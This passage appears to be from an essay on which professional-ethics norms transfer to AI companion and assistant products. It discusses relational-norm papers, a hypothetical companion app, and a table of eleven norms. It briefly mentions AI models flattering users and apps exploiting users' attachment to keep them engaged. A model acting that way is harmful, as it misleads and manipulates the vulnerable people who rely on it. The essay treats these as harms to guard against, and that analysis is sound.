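In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) argue that this problem is fairly new because the same system now does the work of many professions. General principles such as fairness and avoiding harm give it little guidance about a particular job. A lawyer may be partisan and a doctor may ask intrusive questions, although this behavior would be unfair or rude in most other settings. Professionals also disagree about their own ethics. Some writers hold that general morality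 should prevail when it conflicts with a profession's rules, while others think the rules should derive from general morality. Asscher and Musolesi do not take sides, but suggest giving a model a series of similar cases to find out how it balances general morality against professional rules. These tests would not establish how the model ought to balance them.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) starts from relationships instead of professions. People judge the same act differently depending on who does it to whom, so a boss may give an employee orders but not the reverse. The paper sorts what people expect of each other into four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to, and the chatbot replies that they will have to change the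 subject. This would be a bad failure from a wellness app but might be a reasonable limit from a maths tutor.

This approach fits Clara better than the therapist's code does, because the husband asked for a romantic companion, not treatment. It also works for an assistant that changes roles, provided somebody can tell which role it is in. But a company might call its product a friend because friends have fewer duties than therapists, so the product's duties should depend more on what it encourages people to do than on its label. Some duties should hold in every role. For example, a maths tutor whose pupil says she plans to kill herself cannot simply carry on with the lesson.

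Friendship is also a misleading model because Clara's users, unlike friends, need a rule against a third party who profits from their conversations. Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered" because the provider shapes them. The professional rules against self-interest therefore remain useful for the company, even when nobody would mistake Clara for a professional.

### Eleven norms, three questions

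The table applies the questions of harm, mechanism and enforcement to eleven norms, on the assumption that companies bear the duties. A norm transfers in altered form if the harm is present but AI needs a different safeguard.

| Norm | Is the harm present? | What could prevent it? | Who could enforce it? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never claim a licence you lack | Yes: users may trust a false expert | Training, and checks on how characters describe themselves | State regulators, in California for example | **Transfers:** a false title misleads people whoever uses it |
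| Do not exploit a client's attachment | Yes: it can affect very many users | Removing pleas to stay and not training for retention | Regulators in China; courts in Washington State from 2027, for minors | **Transfers:** the company can profit from attachment, as a therapist can |
| Give candid advice | Yes: models flatter users | Training and tests for sycophancy | Courts after an injury; otherwise mainly the company | **Altered:** testers must compare many answers, because users often mistake flattery for fairness |
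| Avoid conflicts of interest | Yes: the company may earn more when people use it more | Keeping revenue goals out of training and the choice of versions | Courts, if they recognise a duty of loyalty | **Altered:** the company cannot give up its interest in revenue, so it must keep it away from the model |
| Keep confidences | Yes: users disclose secrets | Limits on staff access, training and advertising | Privacy regulators and courts | **Altered:** the company must limit its own use too, and courts may still obtain the conversations |
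| Protect people whom a client threatens | Yes, but rarely | Software that flags threats, followed by human review | Legislators and courts | **Altered:** automatic reports would send police to too many innocent people |
| Do not have sex with clients | Yes, for children and people who came for help | Turning off romantic role-play for them | Regulators, mainly for children | **Altered:** adults who choose a romantic app have not asked for treatment |
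| Do not diagnose people you have not examined | Yes: a user can turn a label against someone | Describing behaviour without naming a disorder | Mainly the company; data protection regulators in Europe | **Altered:** the assistant cannot examine the person, but can help the user respond to what they did |
| Practise only with a licence | Yes: advice can be incompetent | Staged approval for each use | A regulator with power to withdraw approval | **Altered:** approval must cover a version of the software and a use, not a person |
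| Consult an independent colleague | Yes: a model may not detect its own errors | Human reviewers, since other models may share the errors | Regulators could require outside review | **Fails between models:** they learn from much of the same text |
| Wait two years before a relationship with a former client | No: a model does not end treatment early to start an affair | Nothing is needed | Nobody | **Fails:** the rule restrains a personal motive that software lacks |
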